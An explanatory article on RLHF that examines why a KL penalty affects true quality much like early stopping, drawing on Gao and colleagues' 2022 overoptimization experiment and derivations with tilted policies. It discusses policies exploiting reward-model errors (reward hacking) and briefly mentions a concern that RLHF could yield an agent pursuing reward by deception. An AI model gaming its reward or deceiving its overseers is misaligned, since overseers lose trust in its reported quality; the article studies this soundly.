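# Why KL Penalties Behave Like Early Stopping in Reward Model Optimization

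## Reward models, KL distance and two ways to limit training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers the second model scores highly. Lambert's (2025) textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems.

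A reward model's scores estimate what people want, and a language model trained too long to maximize them gets worse. To limit the damage, developers commonly either end training early or subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that in their experiments the penalty affected true quality much as early stopping would. The result may not hold in other settings.

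### How RLHF works

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is a well-documented early case, in which the task was to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers started with a language model they had already trained to imitate human-written summaries. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. They usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference policy and measure how far the policy has moved from it.

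Next came the human judgements. Paid labellers saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one, and the team eventually released 64,832 such comparisons. From these they trained a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that turns a post and a summary into a single number. The numbers have to reproduce the labellers' choices by the following rule, in which r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

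P(people prefer response 1 to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first built to rank players in games. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes its use in reward modeling as common and successful.

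In the last step, the policy writes summaries for a batch of posts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make summaries with better-than-expected scores more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can take the policy from a recent version of itself, but not how far it can move in total. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) points out that enough updates can still produce a bad policy, which is why developers add a separate penalty for moving away from the fixed reference policy.

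Best-of-n sampling also uses a reward model, but without further training. The starting model writes n responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The reward model's score is a proxy reward. It tracks quality over the kind of text the labellers saw, but it can also reward irrelevant features. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries that people had edited to improve. When the edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, which suggests a bias towards length. A smaller reward model usually gave summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, although people on that forum aren't asking for advice.

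Errors like these do little harm while the policy writes ordinary summaries, but optimisation favours any text that scores well, including text that scores well by mistake. To test the effect of increasing optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier reward model and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while their predicted quality kept rising. In the most heavily optimised policies, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One such policy summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by stock phrases that it also attached to posts about gymnastics and office passwords, though its summaries still roughly conveyed the gist of each post.

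This rise and fall is overoptimization, the stage of training in which proxy reward keeps climbing while true quality drops. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data but fails on new data of the same kind. In overoptimization the target itself is wrong, and training the policy on more data of the same kind would not correct it.

Measuring the fall in true quality takes many human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters. Its score, the gold reward, is defined as true quality within the experiment, and smaller reward models trained on its preference labels serve as proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the gold model is larger because real human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture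 fully, so the model that replaces them should also be too complex for the proxy to capture fully.

Another check takes fewer resources and uses no gold model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training. Later they diverged, and the reward model not used to train the policies gave the lower score. Bai and colleagues caution that the check misses any error that both reward models share.

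### KL divergence as a distance

To compare runs, researchers need a measure of how far each policy has moved. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀, the KL divergence on a given prompt is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The figure for a whole run is an average over prompts.

The arithmetic is easy to follow for a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C. Suppose the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so the reward model badly overrates C. The table compares the reference policy with three policies that training might produce.

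| Policy | A | B | C | KL distance (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Halfway to C-heavy | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C-heavy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.347 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| B-heavy | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.354 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

For the C-heavy policy, response A contributes 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) = −0.208, B contributes nothing because its probability has not changed, and C contributes 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.555. The total is 0.347 nats. The only positive term is C's, which was rare under the reference policy and is now common. KL distance is most sensitive to this kind of change.

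Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.277 nats. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so "KL distance" is a loose name, as Lambert notes, though everyone uses it. Real policies have far too many responses to sum over, so developers estimate the distance by sampling responses from the policy and averaging log π(y) − log π₀(y). A distance of 10 nats means that this log ratio averages 10. A response with a log ratio of 10 is about 22,000 times as likely under π as under π₀.

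Best-of-n sampling produces surprisingly small KL distances. Stiennon and colleagues give the distance as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. The policy that wrote the fridge summary had a KL distance of 250 nats.

Plots of reward against KL distance often use a square-root scale or put d = √KL on the horizontal axis. Bai and colleagues explain that KL divergence is zero at the reference policy and positive everywhere else, so near that minimum it grows with the square of the change in the policy. Reward has no such minimum there, because the reference policy has not yet been optimised for it, and a small change in the policy changes reward in direct proportion. Reward should therefore grow roughly in proportion to √KL. In the table, the C-heavy policy has gained twice as much proxy reward as the halfway policy (0.60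 against 0.30) at about three and a half times the KL distance. The square roots of the two distances, 0.59 and 0.32, are in nearly the same ratio as the gains. The argument strictly covers only small changes, but Bai and colleagues found an approximately linear relationship between reward and √KL through much of their training.

### The penalty and the early stop

With a KL penalty, training maximises

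E[proxy reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. In practice the optimiser sees this one response at a time, as the reward model's score minus β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The coefficient β is an exchange rate between nats and points of reward. At β = 0.1, moving 10 nats costs one point.

In the three-response case, β = 1 gives the C-heavy policy a penalised score of 1.10 − 0.347 = 0.75, the best of the four. At β = 2 its score falls to 0.41, and the halfway policy scores highest with 0.60. More generally, a penalised run settles where another nat of KL would add less than β of proxy reward. Because the formula doesn't include gold reward, the penalty per nat is the same whether the policy is improving its answers or exploiting the reward model.

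Stiennon and colleagues included the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its outputs near the sort of text the reward model was trained on. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style.

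Early stopping does not change the reward. The developer trains with little or no penalty, saves copies of the policy (checkpoints) during training, and keeps one from before the proxy reward has reached its maximum. The developer can use human ratings or a held-out reward model to guide the choice, or can set a limit on KL distance, in nats, and stop when the policy reaches it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is mainly about how such training generalises, treats stopping at a KL limit as an implicit form of KL regularisation.

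A KL penalty changes every update from the start of training, and the policy eventually settles, whereas early stopping ends the run while the policy is still changing. The penalty coefficient β does not fix the final KL distance in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL distances.

### Moving along the curve or changing it

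Each training method traces a curve of gold reward against KL distance, called the gold–KL frontier. A KL penalty could change where on the curve training ends, or it could change the curve itself, so that the policy has a different gold reward at the same distance. These effects are often confused. A large enough β certainly has the first effect, because it penalizes distance heavily.

The definition of KL divergence allows for the second effect, because KL distance measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy but not in which direction. The C-heavy and B-heavy policies are almost equally far from the reference, at 0.347 and 0.354 nats, but the C-heavy policy has gained no gold reward while the B-heavy policy has more than doubled its gold reward. A penalty would therefore raise the curve if it steered training towards B, but not if it only limited how far training moved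 towards C.

The two outcomes can be shown as plots of gold reward against KL distance, with a separate line for each value of β. Each line starts at the reference policy and follows one run as it trains. In the first plot, the lines overlap. Gold reward rises, peaks and falls in the run without a penalty. A run with a moderate β follows the same curve but stops near the peak, and a run with a large β stops before reaching it. For any gold reward a penalised run reaches, the unpenalised run has an earlier checkpoint with the same reward. In the second plot, the lines separate. At 20 nats, for example, the penalised run has a higher gold reward than the unpenalised run had at the same distance, and no checkpoint of the unpenalised run matches it.

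Final scores alone cannot show whether a KL penalty does better than early stopping. Suppose a penalised run ends at 10 nats with a gold reward of 0.8, and an unpenalised run ends at 100 nats with 0.3. If the unpenalised run also scored 0.8 when it passed 10 nats, stopping it there would have worked as well as the penalty. Runs therefore need to be compared at the same KL distance, and there must be enough of them to distinguish a real difference from chance. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward-model score against final KL distance for a range of penalty coefficients. The points do not rise steadily, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

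The choice of reward on the vertical axis also matters. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that its method, ABC, earned more proxy reward than ordinary RLHF at almost every KL distance. In the three-response case, the C-heavy policy also earns more proxy reward than the B-heavy one at nearly the same distance, even though it is a much worse policy.

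Sources disagree about the effect of the KL penalty. Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, which would raise the curve of gold reward against KL distance. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, measured gold reward directly, and found that the curves overlapped.

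## The 2022 experiment that compared penalties

The finding that contradicts Lambert comes from a short part of a paper by Gao and colleagues, which is mainly about how overoptimization changes with the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. To test the effect of the KL penalty, they trained a policy several times against the same reward model, with a different penalty coefficient each time, and compared proxy reward, gold reward and KL distance across the runs.

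### A gold model in place of labellers

Gao and colleagues based their experiment on InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with the same three steps that Stiennon and colleagues used. Gao and colleagues used the same prompts, which covered many language tasks, and started from GPT-3 models already trained to imitate human-written responses. Their gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on human judgments. No person judged the responses in the new experiment.

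Gao and colleagues made training data for the proxy reward models by having a policy generate two responses to the same prompt and the gold model score both. They labeled the response with the higher score as preferred, however small the difference. They produced 100,000 comparisons and held back 10% to test how well the proxies predicted which response had the higher gold score. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained two smaller ones but left them out because their predictions barely beat chance.

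Reward models do not share a zero point or a scale, so raw proxy and gold scores are not comparable. After the runs, the researchers shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also rescaled each proxy to bring its confidence into line with the gold model's on held-out pairs, because the labels recorded only which response won and not how confident the gold model was. The later claims about the gap between proxy and gold reward depend on these adjustments.

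In the penalty test, the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6 billion. PPO ran with mostly default settings.

### What the penalty changed

The paper plots KL distance over the course of training. Without a penalty, KL distance kept growing roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew at a fairly steady rate. With the higher penalties, KL distance rose more slowly and then levelled off, as expected from the penalised objective.

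A second plot shows gold and proxy reward against KL distance, with a separate line of each for every penalty. The gold lines overlap. A penalised run settled at a smaller KL distance, but up to that point its gold reward matched the unpenalised run's at every distance. Gao and colleagues therefore likened the penalty's effect on gold reward to early stopping.

At the same KL distance, a penalised run had more proxy reward than an unpenalised one, but the researchers could measure no corresponding gain in gold reward, the experiment's measure of how well the policy did the task.

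Whether the penalty increased overoptimization depends on the measure. At a given KL distance, it made no difference to the quality of the responses, but it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so the proxy overstated quality by more. Gao and colleagues gave that larger gap as their reason for setting the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs. The gap would also mislead a developer who has no gold model. Given two equally good policies at the same distance, the developer would choose the one trained with a penalty because its proxy score is higher.

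A higher penalty did not reduce overoptimization at a given KL distance on either measure, contrary to Lambert's claim that it will. The results are consistent with Lambert's other claim, that a run with a higher penalty may need more training steps to reach that distance.

Changing the penalty within PPO did not move the gold curve, but gold reward does not depend on KL distance alone. In the same paper, best-of-n sampling and PPO reached quite different gold rewards at the same KL distance, and PPO used far more KL for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare how much optimisation different methods have applied.

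### Equal gold reward from different policies

A reward model gives a response the same score whichever policy produced it, so two policies that earn different average proxy rewards on the same prompts must produce different responses. The penalised and early-stopped policies were different, even though they had equal gold rewards at equal distances from the reference.

Splitting response A from the earlier three-response example into two versions, A₁ and A₂, shows how this can happen. The two versions are equally likely under the reference policy and score 0 under both reward models. B still scores 1 under both models, and C still scores 2 under the proxy and 0 under the gold model.

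| Policy | A₁ | A₂ | B | C | KL distance (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Wasteful | 0.095 | 0.355 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Economical | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.132 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The wasteful policy has shifted probability from A₁ to A₂. If it gave the two versions equal probability, its KL distance would fall from 0.133 to 0.053 nats and neither reward would change. A KL penalty discourages this drift because it adds distance without raising the proxy reward. The economical policy avoids the drift but uses those nats to make C, the response that the proxy overrates, more likely. Its proxy reward is higher than the wasteful policy's, and its gold reward is the same.

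Gao and colleagues mention that a policy can change in ways that increase KL distance without increasing either kind of reward, but they do not offer this as the explanation for their penalty result. The example was built so that every nat of KL saved went toward a response of no real value. It does not explain why a trained language model would use the saved KL so badly.

Readers asked Gao about this after he posted a summary of the paper on a forum under the name leogao. One found the proxy lines "pretty shocking", since the gold lines alone would suggest that the two kinds of training had learned about the same policy. Gao wasn't sure, but he guessed that the higher-penalty runs take many more steps to reach the same KL distance, and that "those extra steps do something weird". Nobody in the exchange had tested this guess, but it is somewhat plausible, because a penalised policy continues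 to be updated against the same reward model while its distance hardly changes, and each update is another chance to find text that the model overrates.

The same reader argued that the equivalence with early stopping should break down as the proxy improves. A very large proxy with plenty of data would come close to the gold model, so if a penalty yields more proxy reward per nat, it should yield more gold reward per nat too. In reply, leogao suggested that the penalty's advantage in proxy reward might instead vanish as the proxy improves, because it might come entirely from exploiting the reward model's errors during the extra steps, and there would be few errors left to exploit.

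On both the reader's view and Gao's alternative, the proxy and gold lines should behave alike once the proxy is good enough. On the reader's view, this happens because the gold lines separate, which makes the penalty useful, whereas on Gao's alternative the proxy lines converge and the penalty remains a substitute for early stopping. The paper tested the penalty with only one proxy size, so repeating the test with increasingly good proxies would help to decide between the two views.

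Another reader asked for a more direct measurement, the KL divergence between the policy where a penalised run settles and the unpenalised policy at the same distance from the reference. The authors replied in leogao's thread that they did not have the data to hand. Two policies equally far from the reference can be nearly as far from each other. In the table, the wasteful and economical policies are both about 0.13 nats from the reference, and the economical one is 0.12 nats from the wasteful one.

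Gao and colleagues apply a theoretical account of RLHF with a KL penalty to their own runs, which had no penalty, because they consider the penalty equivalent to early stopping in their setting. The overlapping gold lines support that equivalence only for gold reward, whereas the theory describes the policies themselves.

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, raises a related worry about how models trained with RLHF behave on inputs unlike those they trained on. RLHF might produce a model that still predicts text, as the starting model did, but now under a condition such as "this answer is helpful". Or it might produce an agent that pursues reward, possibly by deception. The two could give equally good answers during training and act very differently later. The theory of KL penalties gives some reason to expect the predictor, but Hubinger and colleagues do not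 believe that its formal result carries over to early stopping.

They therefore treat the gold scores as largely irrelevant, because the amount of reward a model earns doesn't determine how it generalises. They also note that the higher proxy reward implies a different policy. Even so, they think the most likely interpretation of the experiment is that some KL regularisation is needed, but it matters little in practice whether it is explicit or comes from stopping early. That may be right, but the overlap in gold reward is weak evidence for it, since by their own argument two models can earn the same reward and still generalise differently.

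### The limit already built into PPO

The runs with no KL penalty were not free of restraint, since PPO's limit on each update still applied. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to make several updates from one batch of samples without letting those updates become destructively large. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm keeps a record of how probable each token was at the time. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) During the updates it tracks the ratio

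w = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. Each token also has an advantage A, an estimate of how much better than expected things turned out after the policy chose it. PPO then maximises the average of

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function limits the ratio w to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.2 in their experiments. A token with a positive advantage therefore stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more probable than it was when the policy generated the batch, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less probable. This limit is soft because updates from other tokens can still move the ratio further.

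After these updates, the policy generates a new batch and π_old becomes the current policy, so each round's limit is measured from a new starting point. Schulman and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats for one round of PPO on a simulated hopping robot, but many small changes can add up to a large one. If a rare token became 20% more probable in each of fifty rounds, it would end up about 9,000 times as probable as at the start.

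Gao and colleagues call the clip an implicit penalty on KL(π_old ‖ π). In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) have since made this exact by proving that the clipped objective has the same gradient as an objective with a KL penalty towards π_old, provided that each sample has its own penalty coefficient. The coefficient is zero wherever the clip is inactive. Where the clip acts, the coefficient takes whatever value cancels the reward's contribution to the gradient, which is negative for tokens with a positive advantage. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, which applies the same β to every nat, the clip has no effect up to a threshold and then stops the sample from contributing to the gradient.

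This implicit penalty doesn't have to be anchored to the policy that generated the batch. PPO uses π_old both to correct for the data having come from an earlier policy and to control the size of the updates. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) separated these two uses and found that any recent policy works for controlling the updates, and that its age is what matters. Clipping limits how fast the policy changes, so KL distance from the reference grows much more slowly, as Gao and colleagues point out, but only as a side effect.

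The penalty test compared PPO's clip alone with the clip plus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, so it had no run without any restraint. Gao and colleagues write that the clip's indirect effect seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they do not know why. Because the gold reward curves overlapped, the difference is presumably in the gap between proxy and gold reward.

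Schulman and colleagues' original PPO experiments also favoured clipping, but they do not provide the missing explanation. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best of several KL penalties averaged 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39. But those penalties kept the policy close to its recent version rather than to a fixed reference, and the robots trained on the same reward that the researchers used to judge them, so there was no separate gold reward that could fall.

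### What one synthetic setting can establish

If the overlap is real, this one case is enough to show that a KL penalty does not always improve quality at a given distance, and that a higher proxy reward at the same distance does not reliably indicate a better policy.

This result is less clear than the others in the paper. When a reader asked whether the researchers had quantified the equivalence with early stopping, they replied in leogao's thread that they had only observed that the gold curves overlap. The penalty could still have a small benefit that is not visible in the curves. The researchers also said they were less confident in this result than in the others because it had proved sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate.

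When asked for details, Gao said that some other hyperparameters had not produced the same behaviour, though he did not list them, and that the behaviour had appeared again in other environments. The paper mentions visually similar results in WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project, but does not specifically mention the penalty test. This evidence shows that the overlap was not a fluke of one set of prompts, but not that it would hold with a different learning rate or batch size.

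The gold model also doesn't fully capture human judgment. Gao and colleagues print a sample of best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave a score of 0.48 to "A sponge" and 0.55 to an answer that defined a pothole as a structural vulnerability that damages passing vehicles. The experiment treats gold scores as the true measure of quality, so the pothole answer counts as better, though most people would disagree.

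Like the split-data check that Bai and colleagues used, the experiment cannot detect a fault that both models miss, so it would not show the benefit of a penalty that prevented one. In the 2023 published version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The penalty test used a proxy a fifth of the gold model's size, so it is more exposed to this problem than the runs with proxies of a few million parameters. The method also does not capture the difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want, which leogao thought might account for most of the difficulty in specifying a good objective for AI systems.

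## Why an ideal penalty and early stopping give the same policies

Gao and colleagues saw the gold curves overlap in an experiment, and in an idealised form of training the overlap follows from algebra. Suppose that the policy can give any probabilities to a fixed set of responses, that the optimiser knows every response's proxy reward exactly, and that it takes small natural gradient steps. A run with a KL penalty and a run without one then pass through the same policies in the same order. Both gold and proxy reward must therefore match at every KL distance, whereas in the 2022 experiment the proxy rewards did not match.

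### The policy that a penalty aims for

Take a single prompt, and write r(y) for the proxy reward of response y. Without a penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the response with the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is instead a reweighted version of the reference policy:

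π_s(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s · r(y)) / Z(s), where s = 1/β

Dividing by Z(s), the sum of the numerators over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the tilted policy, and s is its tilt. At s = 0 it is the reference policy. Raising s to 1 multiplies the odds of a response relative to one that scores one point lower by e, or about 2.7. Raising s to 2 multiplies the reference policy's odds by about 7.4.

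The proof is short. Solving the definition for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π_s(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this into the penalised objective makes the terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_s)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π is the tilted policy and positive otherwise, so only the tilted policy maximizes the objective. Every other policy scores lower on the objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states the result explicitly in this form.

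Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the tilted policy is the posterior. If β = 1 and r(y) is the log of the probability that a text y is inoffensive, then exp(r) is that probability, and the tilted policy is the reference policy conditioned on its text being inoffensive. A larger β flattens the likelihood, so the posterior stays closer to the prior. Their appendix covers the case β = 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for any β and notes that researchers who treat control as probabilistic inference already knew the result.

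A neural network may not be able to represent the tilted policy exactly. Training then moves the network toward the nearest policy it can represent, a process statisticians call variational inference. Korbak and colleagues use this to distinguish failures where the target does not express what people want from failures where the optimiser does not reach the target. In the ideal case the optimiser always reaches the target, so any overoptimization comes from the faulty reward used to define it.

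### The path without a penalty

The only target of an unpenalised run is a collapsed policy. If a developer stops the run early, the policy they get depends on the path the run has taken, which depends on the optimiser.

A softmax policy has one adjustable number θ(y) for each response y, and the response's probability is proportional to exp(θ(y)). Ordinary gradient ascent changes these numbers in the direction that raises reward fastest for a given change in the numbers. Natural gradient ascent uses the direction that raises reward fastest for a given change in the policy, as measured approximately by KL divergence. This method is relevant to practice, since Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, describe PPO as one of several algorithms that generalise it.

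*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that a natural gradient step on a softmax policy multiplies each probability by exp(η · A(y)), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The advantage A(y) is here the response's reward minus the policy's current mean reward. The mean is the same for every response, so it cancels in the rescaling, and each step amounts to multiplying the probabilities by exp(η · r(y)) and rescaling. After k steps from the reference policy, the total multiplier is exp(kη · r(y)), which gives the tilted policy with s = kη.

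Making the steps smaller and more numerous turns them into a continuous flow, in which time t is the total learning rate spent so far:

d/dt log π(y) = r(y) − E[r]

Its solution, starting from the reference policy, is the tilted policy with s = t, so stopping at time t gives exactly the policy that a penalised run with β = 1/t would eventually reach.

Under natural gradient flow, every checkpoint is a posterior, so the Bayesian reading of penalised training carries over completely to early stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) raises doubts about whether it carries over, and those doubts are reasonable for other optimisers.

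### The path with a penalty

So far we have shown only that penalised runs converge to policies on the unpenalised path. Gao and colleagues plotted whole runs, so the policies before convergence matter too.

With a penalty, the optimiser in effect works with the reward r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Suppose that the policy currently has tilt s. Then log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals s · r(y) − log Z, and the effective reward becomes

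(1 − βs) · r(y) + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every response, so it has no effect. What remains is the original reward, scaled down by the factor 1 − βs. The policy moves in the same direction as it would without a penalty, only more slowly:

ds/dt = 1 − βs, which gives s(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β

The tilt s starts growing at the unpenalised speed, then slows as it approaches 1/β. With β = 1, the policy reaches s = 0.5 at time 0.69 and s = 0.9 at time 2.3, compared with times 0.5 and 0.9 without the penalty. The policy stays in the family of tilted policies, so the penalty changes only how fast the tilt grows and the value it approaches.

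Cen and colleagues give the same law in discrete steps for entropy regularisation, which is a KL penalty whose reference policy makes every action equally likely. Their update raises each probability to the power 1 − ηβ, then multiplies it by exp(η · r(y)). If the run starts from equal probabilities, each update changes the tilt from s to (1 − ηβ)s + η. They prove that the policy approaches its target geometrically and reaches it in one step when the learning rate is 1/β.

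The flow also reproduces the broad shape of the KL curves in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, both with and without a penalty. While s is small, the KL distance of a tilted policy is about s²/2 times the variance of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Without a penalty, s equals t, so the KL distance at first grows with the square of time, while adding a penalty makes it level off.

### Four responses, one path

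An example with four responses, labelled poor, fair, good and flawed, shows how gold reward changes along the path. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and their gold rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −4. The reward model is right about the first three but badly overrates the flawed response, which has a probability of only 1% under the reference policy.

A reward model can easily be wrong about rare responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first response 1,000 times with the second but only once with the third. They have a 27% chance of preferring the third response in that single comparison. If they do, the standard fitting method gives the third response an infinitely higher reward than the first, and a fully optimised policy always chooses it.

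| Policy | Poor | Fair | Good | Flawed | KL distance (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (s = 0) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Tilted, s = 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.047 | 0.115 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Tilted, s = 1 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.167 | 0.595 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| Tilted, s = 2 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.242 | 0.695 | 2.871 | 3.31 | −2.24 |

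Gold reward rises from 0.64 to a peak of about 0.78 near s = 0.49, then falls, while proxy reward keeps climbing. A run with β = 2 settles at s = 0.5, almost exactly at the peak, and one with β = 1 settles at s = 1, where the policy is worse than the reference. An unpenalised run passes through both points, at times 0.5 and 1. The run with β = 1 also passes through s = 0.5, so stopping it there would give the same policy as the run with β = 2.

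Zhu and colleagues give closed formulas for KL distance and true reward as functions of the tilt s. The derivative of mean gold reward with respect to s is the covariance of proxy and gold reward under the current policy. Gold reward therefore rises while this covariance is positive, which means that among the responses the policy currently writes, those with higher proxy reward tend to be better. It falls once the covariance is negative. In the example, the covariance is 0.44 at the reference policy, −0.02 at s = 0.5 and −1.49 at s = 1. The reward model's scores for the four responses stay the same throughout, but its errors matter more as the policy puts more probability on the flawed response.

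Researchers can trace this ideal curve for a real language model without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does so by drawing 8,192 responses to each prompt from the reference policy, weighting each one by the exponential of its scaled proxy reward, and computing KL distance and gold reward from the weighted responses. The method can only reweight the responses in the sample, which caps the KL distance at log 8,192, or about 9 nats.

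### The highest proxy reward at each distance

The shortfall formula from the first derivation also says what a penalty cannot do. Compare a tilted policy with any other policy at the same KL distance from the reference. Their penalties are equal and cancel, so the whole shortfall must be in proxy reward:

E_tilted[r] − E_other[r] = β · KL(other ‖ tilted)

The right-hand side is positive unless the two policies are identical, so a tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL distance. Unless every response scores the same, KL distance increases with s, so there is only one tilted policy at each distance. Retuning β therefore gives a tilted policy at a different distance and cannot raise gold reward at the original distance.

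Better policies exist at the same KL divergence from the reference. In the example, tilting the reference policy by the gold reward instead of the proxy, with s = 1.42, also gives a policy 0.595 nats from the reference. Its mean gold reward is 1.55, compared with 0.44 for the proxy-tilted policy. Its mean proxy reward is also 1.55, which is 0.23 less than the proxy-tilted policy's 1.78. This gap equals the KL divergence between the two policies, 0.23 nats, as the formula gives for β = 1.

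Any policy that earns more gold reward at that distance has to give up some proxy reward in this way, so it cannot maximise proxy reward minus β times KL. To get such a policy, a developer has to either stop before reaching the penalised optimum or change the reward, the reference policy, or the divergence used in the penalty (for instance, from KL to χ²).

Changing the reference policy does not always help. Suppose a developer trains with a penalty, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that in the ideal case, k rounds produce a tilt of k/β from the original reference, so the policy stays in the same family. However, true reward in the paper's experiments did not follow this rule.

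### Responses written one token at a time

Treating a response as a single choice ignores that a language model writes one token at a time. The standard description of such a process is a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

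Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the match between penalties and stopping times holds here too. Their penalty D(π, π₀) adds up the KL divergence between the two policies at each state, weighted by how often the trained policy visits that state. The theorem, which they call the central path property, concerns natural gradient flow on the plain reward R, starting from π₀. At every time t, the flow is at the policy that maximises

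R(π) − (1/t) · D(π, π₀)

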